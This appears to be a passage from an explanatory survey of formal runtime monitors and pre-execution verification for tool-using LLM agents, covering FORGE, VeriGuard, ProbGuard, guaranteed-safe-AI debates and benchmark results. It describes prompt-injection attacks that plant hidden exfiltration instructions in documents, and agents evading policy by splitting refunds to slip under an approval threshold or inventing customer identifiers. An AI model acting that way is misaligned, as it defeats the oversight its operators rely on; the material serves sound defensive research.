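The first line labels anything that comes from outside as untrusted. The second passes the label to every event that depends on an untrusted one. Because the rule refers to itself, the label can follow any number of arrows. The next two lines do the same for secrets. The last line blocks any action that carries both labels and sends something outside.

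Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send the email. The email gets the label "untrusted" from the document and "secret" from the file, and FORGE blocks it because it has both. FORGE doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction, so the attacker's wording makes no difference.

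FORGE reaches this verdict before the mail goes out. It holds the tool call, waits until the graph contains everything the call depends on, adds facts about the action and the user's identity, and runs the rules. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always ends, so this step can't leave the agent waiting forever.

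### Writing the shop's third rule

Those rules would block the mail to the courier at step 5, because it depends on the customer's message (untrusted) and the customer's record (secret). But they would also block the confirmation at step 6, which depends on the same two things because the model had the whole conversation in its context when it wrote both mails.

The shop can fix this by recording *whose* data an event may contain:

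```
Secret(e, c) :- ReadsRecord(e, c).
Secret(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d, c).

Deny(a) :- SendsTo(a, r), Outside(r), Secret(a, c), not AddressOf(r, c).
```

Here `Secret(e, c)` means that event e may contain data about customer c. The last rule blocks mail to an outside address r unless r belongs to that customer. It now allows the confirmation and blocks the mail to the courier. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the rule also blocks mail to addresses the shop doesn't know.

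If the agent copies the record into `damage_claim.pdf`, the label still applies, regardless of the file's name. The call that writes the file depends on step 2, and the call that sends the file depends on the call that wrote it.

However, the labels mark everything that may contain a customer's data, even if it doesn't. If the agent reads two customers' records in one conversation, every later mail is labelled as possibly containing data about both, and FORGE would block confirmations to either of them. The shop would have to start a new conversation for each customer. A booking for express collection, which could reveal to the courier that a customer has complained before, would also be labelled. But so would every other booking, so a rule against labelled bookings would stop all collections.

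Missing arrows are more dangerous than extra ones. If another program copies the file and FORGE doesn't record the copying, the new file doesn't get the label and the rule isn't applied to it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on complete mediation and faithful observation. FORGE can't detect a network connection that an agent's code opens directly, unless somebody adds a check at that point.

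The graph can express requirements besides secrecy. In one test, FORGE let a coding agent publish its changes only after a security scan that depended on every edit, so a scan run before a later edit didn't count. In another, agents researching drug side effects needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. With FORGE, they still answered all 15 questions correctly, although the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

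### What FORGE achieved in tests

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first, a strict policy from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids any action with consequences once untrusted content has reached the model. Their own, more selective provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action, and whether values such as a payment's destination come from the user or another trusted source.

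The table shows the results when the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. The tool filter in the second row is a simpler defence, in which a language model decides at the start which tools the task needs.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
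| FORGE, strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The provenance policy stopped almost as many attacks as the strict one and allowed nearly twice as many tasks. It still lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by about 21 percentage points. The tool filter lowered that rate by about 10 points but let through three times as many attacks. A company that handles payments might accept the lower completion rate, while one that answers questions about opening hours probably shouldn't. GPT-4o was also easier to attack than the best models of 2026. With those models, the same policy would prevent fewer attacks and might still block useful work.

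AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempted the harmful call and FORGE stopped it. Without these cases, the success rate under the provenance policy was 0.2%. The remaining attacks changed only the agent's final message to the user, which FORGE didn't check. Xiao and colleagues found the same limitation when they replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models. Their rules reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and 82% of the attacks they missed involved no harmful tool call.

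The agents did better on τ²-bench, where three recent models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times each, always with the written policy in their prompts. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks.

Blocking an action can improve an agent's score because many of the tasks test whether the agent refuses an improper request. For example, a customer might claim to have booked a flight by accident, which isn't a valid reason for cancelling. If the agent gives in and FORGE blocks the cancellation, the booking correctly stays in place. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5% across all airline tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, but FORGE blocked its actions on only two of the 50 tasks,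 so the difference is probably due to chance.

These success rates don't measure compliance very well. The benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database, so an agent can break a rule along the way and still get the full score. In 17 runs without FORGE, an agent looked up products before it had confirmed the customer's identity, and 13 of these runs got the full score.

Speed isn't a serious obstacle. With 32 agents running at once, the median verdict took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds including communication with the agent. In a separate test on recorded requests, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions per second, while the shop's 100 agents produce fewer than two actions per second.

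FORGE has no built-in notion of time, so a rule such as "within 24 hours" needs hand-written timestamp comparisons. Its rules can also refer only to earlier events, so they can require an approval before a refund but not an email after it. The shop could run a temporal monitor alongside FORGE for such rules.

### What the trace has to record

All these tests used systems that recorded what their rules needed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* instead used traces that other people had recorded for other purposes. The researchers replayed these traces of attacks and harmless tasks through MonPoly, without running any agents themselves.

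They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

1. deleting or cancelling something
2. switching off a protection
3. paying or transferring money
4. sending data to somebody else
5. changing a setting or operating a device

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks whose steps each look harmless but together do damage. But they flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs too (29.3%), and with so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The researchers conclude that the rules might help to select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions. Even then, reviewers would have to check many harmless runs.

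The results varied widely between AgentDojo's settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, most attacks move money, but so do most legitimate tasks. In travel, fewer attacks and fewer legitimate tasks involve a payment or a message to an outsider, so the rules rarely applied. We can't learn much about the agent's history from either result, because the rules mostly detected what kind of action the agent took.

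This happened because the recordings contained almost no history to check. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o recordings from AgentDojo contained an explicit approval, and only six of the 483 STAC attacks did. If a recording contains no approvals, "every payment needs an earlier approval" has the same effect as "no payments", so a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. The recordings didn't contain timestamps either, so the researchers could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves.

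Better record-keeping alone wouldn't have solved the problem in AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, which states the task, so the user can't approve any later action. The older τ-bench simulates a full conversation, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recordings the user gave permission before the agent changed something. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

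Where the recordings did contain useful history, a more specific rule worked better. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The calls are the same, but this rule can tell them apart:

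```
ALWAYS  for every account p:
        pay(p)  →  ONCE known_payee(p)
```

The specific rule flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the general rule on payments. It caught 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. The trade-off seems reasonable, although about a quarter of harmless banking runs is still far too many to block. The sample is small, but the improvement also appeared in recordings from other models. In 700 harmless banking runs, the specific rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

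Observation can also fail by accident, as it did in this study. Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks, which left little doubt about how to evaluate the formulas. The error was in the much simpler program that turned tool names into facts. It recognised approvals by looking for pieces of text such as `ack`, short for "acknowledge". But `ack` also occurs in "Slack", the name of a messaging service, so 595 calls that added people to Slack or removed them counted as approvals, and each one silenced the rules for the rest of its run. After the researchers corrected this, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

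They propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state of the system before and after. The shop could record most of this easily, because its software already has the information when the agent calls a tool. To enforce its first rule properly, the shop needs at least the order, amount and time of each approval. It should take these from the system where the manager clicked "approve", because the agent's own statement that a manager agreed isn't evidence.

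Attackers can also falsify a trace's contents, because agents read text that outsiders wrote. A rule that depends on the agent's history then gives the wrong verdict, even though the monitor evaluates it correctly. In the researchers' tests, it helped to accept a fact only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. This protection fails if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

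## Can an agent's plan or program be checked before it runs?

A monitor checks each action without knowing what the agent plans to do next. Suppose the refund agent plans to mail the customer a promise of $620 and then pay it, without asking a manager. No rule forbids sending the promise, so the monitor allows it. The monitor then blocks the payment under rule 1, but the customer already has a written promise that the shop may not want to keep.

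If the agent had been required to submit both steps first, a program could have found the missing approval and rejected the plan before the customer heard anything. But a check made before the plan runs has no tool results to use, so it needs a model of the environment that describes what each action can lead to.

### Exploring every state that a plan can reach

Model checking is an established way to check hardware and software before they run. A model checker starts from an initial state in a model of the system, follows every transition the model allows, and tests whether any state it reaches breaks a rule. Dantas and colleagues name SPIN and NuSMV as examples.

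One language for describing the environment is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the action can happen, and an effect:

```
(:action pay_refund
  :parameters   (?o - order)
  :precondition (open ?o)
  :effect       (and (paid ?o) (not (open ?o))))
```

The precondition doesn't mention the manager, because the payment system would pay out with or without approval. What the shop permits goes into a separate rule in temporal logic. For an order above $500, rule 1 becomes

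`ALWAYS  paid → approved`

The agent now submits this plan for the espresso machine:

1. Ask a manager to approve a $620 refund.
2. If the manager refuses, tell the customer and stop.
3. Otherwise, pay the refund.

In the shop's model, a manager can approve a request, refuse it, or let it expire unanswered after a day. The model checker finds seven states:

| State | Manager's answer | Refund paid? | What can happen next |
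|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not asked yet | No | Agent asks → B |
| B | Awaited | No | Manager approves → C, manager refuses → D, request expires → E |
| C | Yes | No | Agent pays → F |
| D | No | No | Agent tells the customer and stops |
| E | None | No | Agent pays → G |
| F | Yes | Yes | Agent stops |
| G | None | Yes | Rule 1 is already broken |

The checker reports the path A → B → E → G, in which the agent asks for approval, gets no reply and pays anyway. This happens because "otherwise" in step 3 covers silence as well as approval. Tests in which managers always answer would not reveal this mistake.

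The agent can repair the plan by paying only after an approval and asking again if a request expires. State E then leads back to B, and no path reaches G. A run of the new plan could go on forever if no manager ever answers, but the checker still finishes because it has only six states to visit. Once it has visited them all, it has proved that no run of the plan, however long, breaks rule 1 in this model.

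Because the refund agent improvises, it would have to plan as far ahead as it can and submit a new plan whenever a customer writes something unexpected. Each check would then cover only the steps up to the next unexpected message.

### The limits of the model

If the shop's model had left out that requests can expire, states E and G wouldn't exist, and the checker would have passed the faulty plan. The same would happen if the model left out that cancelling an order also triggers a refund. Dantas and colleagues count inaccurate models among the weak points of the approach. Language models often make mistakes when they translate a task into PDDL, as a later section explains.

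The number of states is a separate problem. The repaired plan has six states for one claim, but two agents each handling a claim at the same time have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of states. Ten agents have about 60 million combinations, and the shop's hundred agents have a number with 78 digits. Extra tools have a similar effect, because each yes-or-no fact they add to the model can double the number of states. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

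If the claims don't affect one another, the shop can check one claim and apply the result to all of them. This fails when the agents share something, such as a daily refund budget or an order that two of them can refund. The shop then has to check the agents together, or somebody has to find a simpler model that still includes every way they can interfere. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach whose checks were reliable, complete and scalable while the agent stayed useful.

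### Proving that a program meets its specification

A plan can also be a program. If 200 customers bought a kettle that its maker has recalled, the agent might write a short script to refund them all. A program verifier can try to prove, without running the script, that it behaves correctly for every possible input. Logicians write the claim like this:

`{precondition}  program  {postcondition}`

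If the precondition is true when the program starts, the program will finish and the postcondition will then be true.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply such proofs to the code that guards the agent, and leave the agent's own scripts unproved. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether an action may go ahead. For the shop's first rule, it might write

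```
def may_refund(amount, approved):
    return amount <= 500 or approved
```

with the specification

`{amount > 0}  may_refund(amount, approved)  {result → (amount ≤ 500 or approved)}`

If the language model wrote 5000 instead of 500 in the function, the proof would fail, and the verifier could return an unapproved $620 refund as a counterexample. The proof adds little here because the function is almost a copy of its specification. It would be more useful if the function had separate branches for gift cards, partial refunds and staff orders while the specification still fitted on one line.

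VeriGuard produces its guard in four stages:

1. **Drafting.** A language model turns a request in plain language into a function and a set of preconditions and postconditions.
2. **Validation.** The system looks for ambiguities in the draft and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. **Testing.** It generates test cases and revises the function until they all pass or it reaches a set number of attempts.
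4. **Proof.** Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt, again up to a limit.

VeriGuard is still a monitor because its finished function checks each action at runtime, but its policy code is formally verified before the agent starts.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four language models on ASB, one of the attack benchmarks Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. On average, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A much simpler guard, a language model that judged directly whether each action obeyed the policy, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard (67.3% versus 51.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 85.1%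 versus 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4). Miculicich and colleagues attribute this to VeriGuard blocking only the malicious part of what an agent is doing.

The proofs seem to have contributed little to these results. When the researchers added the stages one at a time, the first draft reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before the proof stage. A proof mainly protects against inputs that nobody thought to test, so a benchmark can't measure this benefit if the tested code already scores perfectly on it.

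Two further tests measured whether VeriGuard enforced access rules correctly. It made the right decision every time for an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients, compared with 81% for hard-coded rules. On web tasks with GPT-4o, it was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 98.4% for AGrail, a learned checker that builds up a memory of policies.

The proof also doesn't show that the function's inputs are true. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in values such as `approved`. If a customer writes "your manager already agreed to this" and the language model enters `True`, the proven function allows the refund. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that users have to check the generated conditions by hand, because the language model may have misunderstood what they wanted.

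### Predicting a violation from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example of a violation that develops gradually. A household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove is harmless, and so is going to the door to fetch a parcel. If the robot is still away in the eleventh minute, it has broken the rule, but there is no action to block, as with the shop's 14-day refund deadline.

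ProbGuard uses past traces to estimate how likely an agent is to stay safe. It describes each situation as a state made up of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one state followed another. These counts give the transition probabilities for a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. For example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%.

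For the shop's deadline, suppose 50 past claims still had no answer from a manager on day 8. Managers answered 30 of them by day 11, and the shop paid all 30 on time. Of the 20 still waiting on day 11, half missed the deadline. The chance that a claim without an answer on day 8 will meet its deadline is

`0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8`

If the shop wants a clerk to step in whenever this chance falls below 0.9, the clerk gets an alert on day 8 and has almost a week to find a manager.

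When the probability of staying safe falls below the threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The researchers tried both on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
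| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings look like a better compromise, but they can't guarantee safety because the agent can ignore them.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, whose control software doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was then 100%, so the extra time is of little use.

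A learned probability can be wrong, and ProbGuard comes with a bound on the error:

`Pr( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ`

Here p is the true probability of staying safe, p̂ is the learned one, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The researchers set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, so with 95% confidence the estimate should be within ten percentage points of the true probability. They calculated that this would take between 185 and 1,016 traces for the car and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. They say they used 30 per scenario or task, so the bound doesn't cover their reported results.

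More traces wouldn't help if the chosen facts left out something important. Suppose managers answer slowly in December but the model doesn't include the month. Traces from the whole year would then give a precise estimate that is too optimistic for December. Adding the month would fix that but would multiply the number of states by twelve. Deadlines also add many states, because ProbGuard represents them as countdowns. A rule that allows 100 steps for a response needs 103 countdown states, which combine with all the other states in the model.

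### Guaranteed safe AI

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending advance checks to advanced AI in general. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

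Their proposal has three parts:

| Part | What it does | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | How banks, managers and customers respond to the agent's actions |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | No customer loses money because of the agent |
| Verifier | Proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't | A program that rejects any plan without such a proof |

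The shop can enforce rule 1 without a world model because the rule is about the agent's actions. A rule such as "No customer loses money because of the agent" is about outcomes, so a verifier would have to predict what happens after a refund or an email, including whether a customer relies on something the agent wrote.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models range from having no model, through simulators nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or that follow provably from the laws of physics. The highest-graded specification is a complete account of everything people might want in every context. The shop's three rules would rank well below that, among handwritten specifications for limited properties. A verifier counts as strong only if it can at least calculate how much of the system's behaviour it hasn't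 yet covered.

### The dispute over world models

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for open-ended settings. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the original paper, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that the proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed but not that the craft would land safely.

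Defenders of this approach reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. It should be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The shop's model might give only a range for how long a bank transfer takes, from one to ten days. A plan that is safe for every delay in that range is safe for the real one. If a transfer takes eleven days, a monitor can detect that the model was wrong and switch to a more cautious backup.

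This works for banks, but people are harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that lets customers react to a message in any way would be sound, but no verifier could use it to prove that a message is harmless. Ruling out some reactions would make the model more useful, but it would be unsound if customers could still react in those ways.

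Every guarantee of this kind depends on its model, so it makes sense to monitor for anomalies that suggest the model is wrong. This seems to answer another comment on the same post, which objects that such monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least

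`(1 − ε)ⁿ`

If the shop's model is wrong once in a thousand steps, the guarantee is about 94% for one hour of an agent's work (60 actions) and about 62% for an eight-hour day (480 actions). The proposal's defenders therefore prefer short time horizons, after which the system must verify the next stretch of work or switch to a safe fallback.

The boldest reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside a neural network that nobody can read. Their proposal ideally needs a model that people can audit, and they concede that it may not be possible to model human behaviour both accurately and clearly. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world,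 and a world model at least makes them explicit.

Many useful applications don't require a model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI systems that translate old software into a safer programming language with a proof that it still works the same way. The refund agent's payments are a similar case, since they involve an order database, a bank and a manager who can respond in only a few ways, but its conversations with customers would require a model of people. The first commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would allow such proofs. This is a fair question because companies want general-purpose agents largely for work that nobody has specified precisely.

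### What has followed since 2024

The largest test of these ideas described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

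The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA cancelled a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18m from that work to an open-source toolkit for AI agents to build formal models and proofs and for people to audit them.

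Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. She made cybersecurity the programme's first focus. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22m on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

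Some of the earlier work on physical systems continues. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies to build and test applications.

ARIA attributes its change of direction to the pace of AI progress, not to a failure of world models. But the new focus avoids much of the dispute. To prove something about a program, engineers mainly need the exact meaning of the programming language, which they can write down, while a supply chain contains people and lorries, which are harder to describe exactly. A programme by the US defence research agency DARPA had already shown, about a decade ago, that formally verified software could be made much harder to attack. For the refund agent, the first benefit might be a monitor with proven code,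 but the agent's plans would still have to be checked against somebody's model of the shop.

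## What happens after an action is blocked, and what is left for people to decide?

Blocking a bad action leaves the task unfinished. After the monitor stopped the refund agent from mailing a customer's record to the courier, the espresso machine was still broken and the courier still had not received a damage claim. Whether the customer gets help depends on what the system does next.

### Four responses to a block

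The simplest response to a blocked action is to end the run. This is safe if leaving the work unfinished does no harm, but sometimes it does. For example, an agent might have cancelled an order and be about to place a corrected one. If the monitor ends the run at that point, the customer has no order.

The system can instead explain the refusal to the agent and let it try again. Palumbo and colleagues did this with the coding agent that had to pass security scans before publishing its work. The agent's task was to add a search function to a small web service, and it wrote code that would have let visitors insert their own commands into the database queries. The code passed its ordinary tests, so the agent tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt and reported which scan was missing. The agent ran that scan, which found the flaw. It then rewrote the code, passed the scans and published.

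A retry also gives the agent another chance to get round the rule. If the agent learns from the refusal that refunds above $500 need approval, it may try two refunds of $310. A formal monitor at least returns the same result each time the agent repeats a call in the same situation. A learned checker that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through at least one of three dangerous attempts 43% of the time, if its errors were independent. Errors on near-identical attempts probably aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower.

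Limiting what the agent sees when it retries can help. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, a manager's agent asked a colleague's personal agent whether the colleague was free that week. The personal agent's first reply mentioned his doctor's appointments and a dinner with his parents, and FORGE blocked it. On the second attempt, the personal agent saw only its rejected reply and the reason for the refusal, not the private messages it had drawn on, so it could remove information but not look up more. The new reply gave only days and times. The privacy rule relied on a language model to recognise private reasons, so it carried no formal guarantee.

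A third response is to substitute a safe action. If the agent proposes a refund to card 7756, the monitor could send the money to the original card, 0031. The agent has to know about the change, or it will tell the customer to expect the money on the wrong card. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the choice to the agent. When the system blocks a call, it suggests either corrected arguments or another call that has to come first. The paper found that agents without such advice can keep repeating blocked calls.

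MENTOR also looks further ahead than an ordinary monitor. It treats a run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results. Before any run starts, it works out which calls in each position would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the task closer to completion. It also blocks the agent from finishing while a required step is outstanding. The shop could use this to stop the refund agent from closing a conversation before paying an approved refund, although the agent could still waste time on harmless actions until it runs out of rounds.

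Finally, the system can ask a person. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026), a paper about software development, proposes a rule for when to do so. If the agent can repair the violation, it gets a limited number of retries. A person decides only if the retries run out or if only a person can resolve the conflict. At the shop, the agent can correct a mistyped card number by itself, but a person has to decide what to do when rule 3 conflicts with a courier's need for the customer's address.

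### Counting safe successes

A low number of harmful actions doesn't show that any of these responses works. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) points out that a system can reduce its harmful actions to zero by declining everything. The safe success rate avoids this problem because it counts a task only if the agent completes it correctly and obeys the policy throughout.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, scores runs in a similar way. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history. An agent that deletes the whole history does what the user asked, but it fails because it also deletes entries it should have kept.

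Suppose that without a monitor, the shop's agent settles 90 of 100 claims correctly but breaks a rule in 20 of those 90. Its ordinary success rate is 90% and its safe success rate is 70%. The shop then adds a monitor that blocks every violation. If the agent recovers in 15 of the 20 blocked cases, the safe success rate rises to 85%. If it never recovers, the safe success rate stays at 70% and the ordinary rate also falls to 70%.

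The monitor doesn't lower the safe success rate in either case, because a monitor that blocks only real violations never interrupts a run that would have been both safe and correct. A monitor can lower the rate only by raising false alarms or using up time that the agent needed.

### The verifier tax

The best-known evidence that blocking unsafe actions doesn't lead agents to succeed safely is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, a checker in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their field, but the original paper supports a narrower conclusion than the one they report.

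Sah and colleagues ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, for a total of 2,970 runs. The model that played the agent also judged each proposed action, with the policy's rules in its prompt, so the checker was not a formal monitor. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went ahead anyway.

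An audit program then examined every run for violations, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed safely and the share they completed while breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Safe success without checker | Safe success with checker | Unsafe success without checker | Unsafe success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
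| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the checker, and the checker didn't lower it in any of the four settings. The 94% figure (94.1% in the paper) comes from one of those settings, GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks.

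The checker intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals, yet almost every success in that setting was unsafe, probably because the checker was not looking for by far the most common violation, the use of invented identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The audit counts such a search as a violation, but the checker's prompt, printed in the paper, tells it to approve every tool that searches for a customer.

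Blocked agents in the paper's runs also rarely seemed to get trapped in a cycle of unsafe attempts. More than 95% of rejections were not followed directly by another, and only 28 runs had three or more in a row. Agents completed few tasks even without a block, succeeding on 21.3% in runs with no rejections or tool errors. The rate was 18.7% in runs where the checker had rejected something but no tool call had failed, and 7.7% in runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

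The checker's overhead is better established. Agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per run with the checker, and Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for this overhead.

As a remedy, they propose that a program should reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result, a rule similar to the provenance rules in FORGE. In practice, the program would also have to accept identifiers that the customer supplies. With that addition, the rule would have stopped the search for John Doe without anyone judging the agent's motives.

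Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as "very low", the bottom of a four-level scale, because it comes from one study of one narrow kind of task. They give seven of their nine main claims the same rating. The claim they rate here is that enforcement reduces safe success, but the original results don't show that.

### Why FORGE's agents did better

FORGE raised average success on τ²-bench's airline tasks by almost seven percentage points, and agents usually recovered when it blocked them. Of the 68 airline runs with at least one blocked action, 52 still succeeded (76.5%). On the shop tasks, 108 of 131 did (82.4%). The two studies differ in almost every respect:

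| | Sah and colleagues | Palumbo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Checker | The agent's own model, with the rules in its prompt | Datalog rules |
| Simulated customer | Qwen2.5-7B, a small model | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Tasks completed without checker | 4.9% to 28.7% | 63.0% to 88.4% |
| Tasks completed with checker | 5.5% to 25.3% | 77.5% to 89.0% |
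| Added cost | 2.0 to 2.8 times the text | Less than 4% in fees for the models |

The model's capability is probably the largest factor. An agent that completes only a fifth of its tasks when nothing is blocked has little chance of finding a permitted alternative after a refusal. Prifti and colleagues found a similar threshold when they gave agents real software bugs to fix. Giving the agents a method as written instructions made no difference, but enforcing each step in software raised the share of bugs they fixed by 14 to 22 percentage points. This benefit disappeared when the model was too weak.

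Dantas and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis about why weaker models might struggle. If a model has seen few refusals in training, a block puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation. In the worst case, the number of mistakes then grows with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

Feedback may matter too. Both systems told the agent why they had refused, but FORGE often also told it what to do next. When FORGE blocked the agents that needed approval to query the drug database, it told them which tool to call and to keep calling it until they had approval, and all 15 runs recovered.

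The policies also differed in what they covered. FORGE's rules checked bookings, payments and eligibility against data from the airline's or shop's own systems, while Sah and colleagues' checker missed the most common violation.

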